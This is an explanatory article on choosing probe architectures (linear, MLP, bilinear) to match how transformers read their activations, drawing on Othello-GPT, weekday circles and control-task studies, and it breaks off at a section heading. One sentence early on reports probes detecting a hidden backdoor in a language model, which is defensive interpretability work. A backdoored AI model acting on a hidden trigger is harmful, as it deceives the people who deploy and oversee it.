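# Choosing probe architectures that match how a neural network reads its own information

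## What a probe is and how a transformer reads its own activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the internal activations of a neural network. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A language model produces a vector of them, often several thousand numbers long, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. The model's developers do not choose what these numbers represent. If a probe can predict from the vector for "keys" that the word is plural, that vector carries information about grammatical number.

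Probing came from neuroscience. In the early 2000s, researchers trained classifiers on brain scans to work out what a person was seeing, and several groups later applied the method to artificial networks, as *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) recounts. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates perhaps the first such studies of language to 2015, when researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Probes are now also used as detectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes simple probes that detected a hidden backdoor in a language model, although the probes' training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

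A probe can be a weighted sum, a small neural network or a product of two token vectors, and one form may find a property that another misses. One proposal for choosing the form is to copy the operation the network itself uses to read its activations. Judging this proposal requires knowing how researchers train probes and what operations a network can use to read its activations.

### Training a probe

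The researcher first freezes the network's weights and runs the network on examples with known labels, such as sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech. At a chosen layer, the researcher records the activation h for each example and pairs it with the label z. An optimiser then adjusts only the probe's weights to make its predictions fit the labels. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out examples, which were not used for fitting.

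Belinkov points out that the resulting accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. It also depends on where the researcher takes the activations. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) froze nine open language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and averaged the activations of each text's tokens into one vector. They then fitted linear probes for 24 text-classification tasks at every layer and at several places inside each layer, which took more than 54,000 evaluations.

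Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write out the three basic types of probe. The linear probe is

p(z | h) = softmax(A h + b)

The matrix A has one row per label, and each row produces a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The softmax function turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, the probe reduces to a threshold on a single weighted sum, w·h + b > 0, which divides the activation space in two along a flat boundary.

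An MLP probe (for "multi-layer perceptron") puts a non-linear step between two matrices. Leaving out constant terms, the version with one hidden layer is

p(z | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h))

Here g is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without g, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. Given enough hidden units, the probe can approximate practically any function of h.

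A bilinear probe scores a pair of activations:

s(i, j) = hⱼᵀ A hᵢ

Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe to predict, for each word i in a sentence, which word j is its grammatical parent, with a softmax over all the candidates j. The score, hⱼᵀAhᵢ, is a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one coordinate of hⱼ by one coordinate of hᵢ, with the weights given by the matrix A. A linear probe applied to the two concatenated vectors cannot compute these products. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, A has almost 17 million entries. Writing it as A = KᵀQ, where K and Q have 128 rows each, cuts the count to about one million and gives the probe the same form as an attention head.

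### The readers in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. In a transformer, each token has a vector that starts as the token's embedding, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The parts of the network that take it as input are its readers. They all start with a linear projection of the vector, but they differ in what they do next.

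The simplest reader is the unembedding, the matrix U at the end of the network. It computes U h, which gives one score for each token that could come next, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The linear probe has the same form.

An attention head moves information between tokens, and it reads the residual stream in two different ways. One determines where the information comes from. The head multiplies the vector of the current token i by a query matrix Q, multiplies the vector of each token j that it can attend to by a key matrix K, and takes the dot product:

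score(i, j) = (Q hᵢ)ᵀ(K hⱼ) / √m

where m is the number of dimensions in the head. Since this equals hᵢᵀ(QᵀK)hⱼ / √m, the score is bilinear in the two activations. A softmax over j then turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ. The other determines what the head moves. It multiplies each hⱼ by a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and adds the weighted sum to the stream of token i:

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ O V hⱼ

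For a given set of attention weights, an attention head's output is linear in the activations. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing which tokens to read and moving content from them are separable operations, so a probe design based on an attention head needs to specify which operation it copies. A probe for the content that a head moves would be linear, and a probe for its choice of tokens would be bilinear.

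The MLP layer works on one token at a time, so it can combine facts about two tokens only after an attention head has brought both into the same vector. In its classic form it computes W₂ σ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂, which is a linear map followed by a non-linear function σ and a second linear map. Many recent models use a gated version that computes two linear projections of h, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate, so attention is not the only component that multiplies activations together.

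### Normalisation and position

The formulas so far leave out two steps that stand between the residual stream and its readers. Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, is a convenient example because Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe its architecture in full. It applies a normalisation called RMSNorm before every attention layer, before every MLP layer and before the unembedding:

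RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

The operation divides the vector by the root-mean-square size of its coordinates, then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor γ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Elhage and colleagues ignore this step in their analysis because one can merge it into the neighbouring weight matrices, except for a scaling that varies with the input. That scaling matters for a probe because model components that read the normalised vector receive almost no information about the overall length of h, while a probe on the raw residual stream has access to it.

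Odonnat and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy depends on where the activations are measured. Probes on the normalised input to the MLP layer, at 60% of the network's depth, beat probes on the final residual stream in all nine language models, by 2.4 percentage points on average. Probes on the raw residual stream after the same layer gained about half a point. These results support taking activations where a component of the network receives them, but they don't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the second measurement also includes the MLP layer's output.

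The other step concerns position. A plain query-key product does not depend on how far apart two tokens are, so many current models rotate the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, a method known as rotary position embedding. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the property that makes it useful:

(R(i) q)ᵀ(R(j) k) = qᵀ R(j − i) k

The score depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their absolute positions. A bilinear probe with a single matrix A can therefore reproduce a rotated head at only one distance. Open-1B also normalises each query and key before rotating it, so the score depends on the angle between the two vectors, not on their lengths, and is strictly speaking no longer bilinear.

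Attention layers differ between models. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 rotates only part of each head to encode position, and *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models that use no rotation. Some layers have no softmax attention for a probe to copy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *ArchSpace* that three of every four attention-type layers in Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. A researcher who wants a probe to match how a model reads its activations therefore has to check the design of each layer in that model.

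### An example: number agreement

A small example shows how much the form of a probe can matter. The activations of a noun and a verb each carry a feature for grammatical number, x for the noun and y for the verb, equal to +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The probe has to predict whether the noun and verb agree, as they do in "the keys are" and "the key is".

| x (noun) | y (verb) | Agree? | Linear rule: x + y > 1 | Product rule: xy > 0 |
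|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | yes | yes |
| +1 | −1 | no | no | no |
| −1 | +1 | no | no | no |
| −1 | −1 | yes | no (wrong) | yes |

The linear rule in the table gets three cases right, and no other linear rule does better. Suppose w₁x + w₂y + b were positive for exactly the pairs that agree. The plural pair requires w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and the singular pair requires −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives b > 0. The mismatched pairs require w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. The product xy is +1 when the words agree and −1 when they do not.

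An attention head can compute that product directly. Suppose grammatical number lies along a unit vector u, and everything else in the vectors is orthogonal to it. If Q and K each consist of the single row uᵀ, the query for the verb is y, the key for the noun is x, and the score is xy. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb then scores +1 with "keys" and −1 with "cabinet". A softmax over just those two nouns gives "keys" a weight of 0.88. Tripling Q would raise the weight to 0.998.

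An MLP probe that receives both vectors side by side also succeeds, and it needs only two hidden units, since ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) − 1 equals xy in all four cases. But we couldn't tell from its success whether the network multiplies the two features, adds them and takes the absolute value, or does neither. A linear probe would also succeed if an earlier layer had already computed whether the features agree and written the result along a separate direction.

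The activations carry the same information throughout: x and y together settle the answer. Whether a researcher finds it depends on the probe.

### Two opposite errors, and four words to keep apart

A probe that is too weak misses information the network can read. A researcher who tried only linear probes on x and y would get at most 75% accuracy on a balanced set of examples. They might conclude that the network has no information about agreement, even though a single attention head could detect it.

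A probe that is too expressive can compute something that the network never computes. If a network tracked the grammatical number of every word but no component compared a noun with a verb, the MLP and bilinear probes would still reach 100%, because the comparison takes place inside the probe. Hewitt and Liang warn that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input, given enough labelled examples. Ivanova and colleagues write that neuroscientists know this problem as "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough classifier could identify objects from retinal signals, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

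Much of the confusion about probes comes from vague terms for what a successful probe shows. Belinkov found that researchers took high accuracy as a sign of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms. Four narrower terms are enough here.

Information is present if some function, however complicated, could recover it from the activations at better than chance, so presence depends only on the activations. Information is decodable if a specified kind of probe can recover it, so a claim that information is decodable must name the kind of probe. In the example, agreement is decodable by a bilinear probe but not by a linear one.

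Information is readable by a component if some setting of the component's weights would extract it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) describes this as what a component "could extract" and treats it as an upper limit on what the component does extract. Agreement is readable by an attention head with access to both words, but not by the unembedding at the verb's position as long as that position's vector holds only y. A linear probe that fails on that vector correctly shows that the unembedding can't read agreement there.

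Information is used if it has a causal effect on what the network goes on to compute or output. A component can use only information it can read, and it can read only information that is present, but information may be present without being readable, or readable without being used. For example, a head's trained query and key matrices may ignore grammatical number, or the head may respond to agreement but later layers may discard its output. Barez and colleagues also mention information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Probe accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether information is used. A researcher has to change the activation and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

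### Five views on the form of a probe

Pimentel and colleagues sort earlier proposals into three principles and add a fourth. A fifth position comes from work that takes its readings from the network's existing components.

- A probe should be linear, because the network's last layer reads linearly and training pushes information into a form that such a layer can separate.
- A probe should be simple, so that its accuracy reflects the activations and not its own learning, which researchers check with selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real labels and on randomly assigned ones.
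- A probe should be as complex as it needs to be to extract all the information present.
- A probe should copy the form of the component that reads the activations, as the attentional probe copies an attention head to estimate V-information, the information that functions of a given form can extract.
- A probe should use the network's own trained weights, such as the query and key matrices of an existing head, and learn as little as possible itself.

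## The view that probes should be linear because the network reads linearly

The argument for linear probes begins with the last layer of an image classifier, the kind of network studied in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). This layer has the same form as a linear probe, so it can tell the classes apart only if flat boundaries separate them in the activations it receives. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable, and a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how separable they already are there.

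Successive layers make the answer easier for a simple reader to extract, but measuring information alone would not reveal this progress. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so no layer can add information about the image. Whether a photograph shows a lion, for example, is one bit, and that bit is already in the pixels. A probe of unlimited power could find it there and would show no improvement at any later layer.

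Alain and Bengio measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes. A linear probe on the input pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error rate fell to 94% after the first of the sixteen blocks they measured, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, where the network shrinks its image grid. They also built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed its first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

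Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason to prefer linear probes. Fitting one with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum. If the probe does badly, the researcher can usually rule out failed training as the cause. Multi-layer probes lack this property, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

However, linear separability can improve from layer to layer without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. The argument is also narrow, because these probes predicted the same classes as the network's last layer. It does not imply that a language model must make grammatical number linearly separable in its middle layers, where attention heads and MLP layers read the information next.

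### The argument from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have an argument for linear probes that does apply to the middle of a network. Ivanova and colleagues report that many neuroscientists use only linear decoders because they think these most faithfully model what a downstream brain region can extract. In the simplest picture, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the total is high enough.

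The closest counterpart to a two-label linear probe in a transformer is a single hidden unit of a classic MLP layer, which computes a weighted sum of the same form. If the probe detects a property along some direction, a hidden unit with the same weights could respond to that property.

If a linear probe succeeds, the next layer could read the property too, but the layer may still be able to read it when the probe fails. Ivanova and colleagues point out that many computations in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, are non-linear, so a real neuron can extract more than a linear decoder can. They add that most layer-to-layer steps in language models are also non-linear. In the number-agreement example, no linear probe could detect whether the noun and verb agreed, but a probe with two hidden units could.

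Ivanova and colleagues also give a reason for using linear probes that applies whether or not the next component reads linearly. When the aim is to learn how a network arranges its information, the form of the probe is a hypothesis about that arrangement, and finding simple structure in a highly non-linear system is interesting in itself.

### The invariant-subspace theorem

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tried to turn the intuition into a theorem about transformers. They start from two places where a transformer reads its residual stream linearly: the unembedding, and the value and output matrices through which an attention head moves content. They claim that any feature read through such an interface must lie in the same subspace in every context. For instance, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would place the France feature in the same subspace.

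The theorem covers what they call communicable features. A feature f assigns a value to each context c, where a context is a text together with a position in it. The feature is communicable if at least two contexts share a value and if some fixed weighting φ of the unembedding's outputs recovers it:

φᵀ U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here U is the unembedding, h(c) is the activation and g turns the feature's value into a number. The proof then takes four steps.

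1. Define w = Uᵀφ. The left side of the equation becomes w·h(c), a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.
2. If two contexts have the same feature value, they have the same w·h. Their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w.
3. Split each activation into a part h_f(c) that accounts for the value of w·h(c) and a remainder orthogonal to w.
4. Take the subspace spanned by all the parts h_f(c). It depends on the feature and on the interface, not on any single context.

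Step 3 has a gap. Saurez and colleagues call the split unique, but any vector with the right dot product with w could serve as h_f(c). Requiring h_f(c) to be parallel to w repairs the proof but shrinks the subspace to the line along w. The result is then just a basic fact of linear algebra, that w·h depends only on the component of h along w. This is equally true when h is the pixels of an image or the activations of an untrained network.

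The result therefore depends on the definition of a communicable feature, which already assumes that a linear readout recovers the feature in every context. The theorem does not establish which features meet that condition, and a researcher choosing a probe needs to know this. Suppose an attention head has copied the noun's number x into the vector of the verb, next to the verb's own number y. No weighting φ recovers their product, so agreement is not communicable in this sense, although a gated MLP layer could compute it in one step. The interfaces assumed by the theorem do not include MLP layers or query-key products. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that features working through query-key routing may not behave the same way.

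They do give a separate argument that many features should meet the condition. A language model may have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only about 4,000 dimensions, so the tokens can't all have orthogonal directions in the unembedding. They argue that the most efficient arrangement is to build each token's vector from shared features such as "mammal" or "European", which the unembedding can then read linearly. This is a plausible account of what training favours, but the proof compares this arrangement with only one alternative, a separate direction for every token.

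Their experiments on language models support the idea that some concepts have shared directions. They took the vectors that Llama 3 8B produced for class names such as "France", subtracted the average over all the classes, and used the results as probes without any training. With the best attention head, the probes correctly classified 84% of descriptions of animals into six classes, 83% of descriptions of countries into five, and 52% of emotional sentences into six. Choosing the best of many heads inflates these figures, but all three are far above chance. The theorem alone does not imply this success, because the direction along which a component reads a feature may differ from the direction of the vector that a word produces.

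### What happens when the last layer is not linear

Saurez and colleagues also tested a network without a linear reader. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. Given a and b, the network has to find the number c between 0 and 96 for which b × c leaves remainder a when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1. The network's last layer was an MLP instead of the usual linear unembedding. A linear probe was trained to predict the answer from the same final activations that the MLP received, but it did not affect the network's training.

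The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation examples, and the linear probe reached about 20%. Chance would be about 1%, so the linear probe recovered some of the information, but it missed most of what the network's own last layer could read.

Some training runs turned out differently. In those runs the network arranged its representations in circles, a pattern known as Fourier structure, and there the linear probe succeeded as well. The reason is a short calculation. If the activation contains the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 2πkc/97 for some whole number k, a linear probe can give each candidate answer c′ the score

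cos θ cos θ′ + sin θ sin θ′ = cos(θ − θ′)

with θ′ = 2πkc′/97. The values cos θ′ and sin θ′ are fixed weights, so the score is linear in the activation, and it is highest when c′ = c.

With a linear last layer, the result would have been certain in advance, because a linear last layer that reaches 95% is itself a linear probe that reaches 95%. The experiment is informative because the MLP reader allowed the network to use a form that linear probes read poorly. Both of the network's attention layers still moved content linearly, but this did not make the answer linearly readable at the end. The experiment is good evidence that the form of the reader shapes the form of the representation. It supports linear probes only where the reader is linear, and here a matched probe would have been an MLP.

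A linear unembedding does not by itself determine whether a linear probe will work. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on its final activation only through dot products with differences between unembedding vectors. If those differences do not span the whole space, one can distort the activations in directions orthogonal to all of them without changing any probability. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models with identical next-token probabilities must match, up to a linear transformation, in the part of the space that affects the dot products, but may differ arbitrarily elsewhere. Under suitable conditions, a linear probe for a given question then works in all such models or in none of them.

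Real models look more linear than they need to be, given this freedom. When researchers plot the main directions of variation in a model's activations, they often find parallel lines between related pairs of words. Large distortions in the unread directions would hide that pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the unembedding vectors may span the whole space, or that the training algorithm and architecture may favour linear arrangements for reasons outside their theory.

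### The Othello board

The best-known test of linear probes on a transformer used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player captures the opponent's discs by enclosing a row of them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves without ever showing it the board. After training on 20 million synthetic games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

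Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% they had on an untrained network. MLP probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Their extra power could not explain this result by itself, since they still had an error rate of about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a non-linear form.

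In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network with different labels. Their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
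| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels are related by the same product as in the number-agreement example. Let o be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when ot = +1. If the activation holds o and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but cannot multiply them. The MLP probe could multiply them, so it recovered colours by doing a calculation that the network did not need to do.

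Nanda and colleagues supported the new labels with interventions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which used gradient descent through the MLP probe, achieved 0.12. The network's predictions therefore depend on these directions. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network tracks ownership.

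So the probe was strong enough, but the label was wrong. Researchers could have inferred the better label from the rules of the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that a player only needs to know which discs are their own and which are the opponent's to decide whether a move is legal.

The linear description also let Nanda and colleagues trace where the information came from. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, any linear readout of it splits into one contribution per component, whereas an MLP probe's output has no such simple breakdown. They used the linear breakdown to explain how the network tracks empty squares. When a player makes a move, attention heads in the first layer write a vector into the stream that points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86.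 A probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before those heads and 98.9% accurate just after them.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the principle, because almost any representation can count as linear if a researcher may change the label whenever a linear probe fails. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. The claim that a network represents something linearly is meaningful only if there is a reason to choose the label besides the probe's accuracy. In Othello, the rules of the game and the interventions both provided such a reason.

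### Days on a circle

Some features do not fit on a single line, however they are labeled. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. A linear probe trained to output a day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, would fit this arrangement poorly, because Sunday and Monday are next to each other on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

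The day-number probe again fails because of its label, and a linear probe with two outputs avoids the problem. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to their five main directions of variation and fitted a linear map from these to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)) for day α. An ordinary seven-way linear classifier would also work, for the same reason as in the division experiment. With seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius one, the right day scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Engels and colleagues call the features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

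They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so a linear probe can find a structure that seems suited to a task in a model that can't do that task.

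A linear probe can read a day's position on the circle, but adding two days to Monday takes a different operation. If the starting day has angle a and the number of days to add has angle b, the answer's first coordinate is cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A component that computed the sum this way would have to multiply coordinates from two sources, as a bilinear probe does. The calculation would therefore need a different probe from the one that reads the starting day.

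Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. A follow-up, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), casts doubt on the circle. It tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the positions between days, using 22 different hours in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". The time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

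Almost all the variation due to the hour lay outside the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts that end just before the model names an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They had also found a direction outside the plane by comparing "early" with "late" phrases. Moving the activation equally far along that direction shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

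These results are consistent with the linear principle, but they change which label the probe should predict. A linear classifier for the seven days, with a second linear probe for the hour, fits the evidence better than a probe that predicts a continuous angle. The angle probe would still return a value for a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, but the model doesn't seem to treat that point as a time. Distance from the centre is also meaningful. When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved inwards along the line for one of them rather than around the circle towards the other. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

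### A code that no direction can read

The clearest counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store all their information about it in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. GRUs are recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much each new token changes the vector. Networks of all sizes repeated between 95% and 100% of sequences exactly.

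The smallest networks stored the tokens at different scales instead of in different directions. They added each new token to the vector at a smaller scale than the one before, so the tokens were nested like the layers of an onion. A simplified example with one coordinate shows why a linear probe fails. Let x₁ and x₂ be two stored values, each +1 or −1, and let h = x₁ + 0.1x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
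| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

A threshold at zero recovers x₁, but no threshold recovers x₂ because its positive and negative cases alternate along the line. Recovering x₂ requires finding x₁ first, subtracting it, and then taking the sign of what is left.

Csordás and colleagues tested for linear storage with interventions. They searched for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, swapped the contents of chosen subspaces between two runs of the network, and checked whether the output changed only at the corresponding positions. When this failed, they looked instead for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they tested the onion code by subtracting a vector for the old token and adding one for the new token, both scaled according to position.

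| Size of the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

At size 256 the label was the main problem, since pairs worked where single tokens did not. At sizes 48 and 64 the linear search failed with both labels, and only the non-linear method succeeded. The same search did find linear subspaces in equally small networks that solved the same kind of task without receiving their own outputs as input, so the search method doesn't explain the failure, and linear tools were too weak for the smallest networks.

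These networks had a linear output layer, as language models do. That layer only has to read the token due at the current step. The tokens stored for later steps first pass through the gates and other non-linear operations, which can peel off one layer of the onion at a time. A linear output layer therefore pushes a network to represent its next output linearly, but puts much less pressure on how it stores later tokens.

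It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network gives each token its own subspace when it has enough room for the task, and a vector with thousands of dimensions has far more room than one with 48. But a language model also has far more to store. Engels and colleagues build on the common hypothesis that a language model's activations hold many more features than they have dimensions. If so, a large vector does not guarantee a linear code.

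## The view that probes should be simple, tested with control tasks

Researchers who favour simple probes often choose linear ones too, but for a different reason. The argument for linear probes is based on how the network reads its activations, whereas Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's own training.

They worried that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A probe can do well even more easily at part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most words nearly always take the same tag, so the probe only has to recognise each word and memorise its usual tag.

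To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, which have no other solution.

### How to build a control task

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "cats", and a token is one occurrence of that word in a text. In a control task, the researcher picks a rule at random for each type, and every token of that type follows it. Building a control task for part-of-speech tagging takes four steps.

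1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, so that each tag stays about as frequent as in the real data.
3. Replace the real tag of each token with the tag drawn for its type, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

The other control task is paired with dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent. The label is a position in the sentence, and a fixed position such as "word 12" would not exist in shorter sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word type one of three attachment rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

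The table applies both procedures to an invented sentence, "dogs chase cats and cats chase mice".

| Position | Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real parent | Control rule | Control parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dogs | noun | adjective | 2 | self | 1 |
| 2 | chase | verb | noun | none (root) | last | 7 |
| 3 | cats | noun | preposition | 2 | first | 1 |
| 4 | and | conjunction | noun | 2 | self | 4 |
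| 5 | cats | noun | preposition | 6 | first | 1 |
| 6 | chase | verb | noun | 2 | last | 7 |
| 7 | mice | noun | verb | 6 | first | 1 |

The two tokens of "cats" have different parents in the real task and the same parent in the control task. English grammar doesn't help predict the control labels, so the probe has to identify the word from its activation and output the label it memorised for that word in training. It can only guess the labels of words that did not appear in training, so the highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose types appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

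Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model in which two layers of recurrent networks read each sentence in both directions. They trained the probes on the first layer's activations for 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations. By default, the MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer and were trained without dropout, which sets a random share of a network's inputs to zero during training.

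| Task | Probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
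| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 0.4 dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 0.4 dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 0.4 dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |

On part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The MLP has more than a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, and nearly all of that extra capacity helped only with memorising. The linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too.

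On dependency edges, the bilinear probe was more selective and the MLPs were more accurate, but the size of the difference depends on the setting. In their discussion, Hewitt and Liang give selectivities of 16.7 for the bilinear probe and −0.7 and 1.3 for the two MLPs, and describe the comparison as unregularised. Their table shows that 16.7 and 1.3 come from probes with dropout and −0.7 from a probe without it. At default settings, the bilinear probe leads the MLP with one hidden layer by 7.3 points, rather than the 17.4 that the figures in their discussion imply.

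Hewitt and Liang found that MLP probes were more accurate than bilinear ones, and concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. This is not evidence against matching a probe to how the network reads its own information, because ELMo has no attention heads and therefore no component that a bilinear probe matches.

They also tried to make the MLPs more selective. The most effective change for tagging was to shrink the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tagging but damaged accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked for both tasks at the right strength, which was hard to guess in advance. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, slightly lowered the MLPs' selectivity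 on tagging.

### Why the ranking of layers changes

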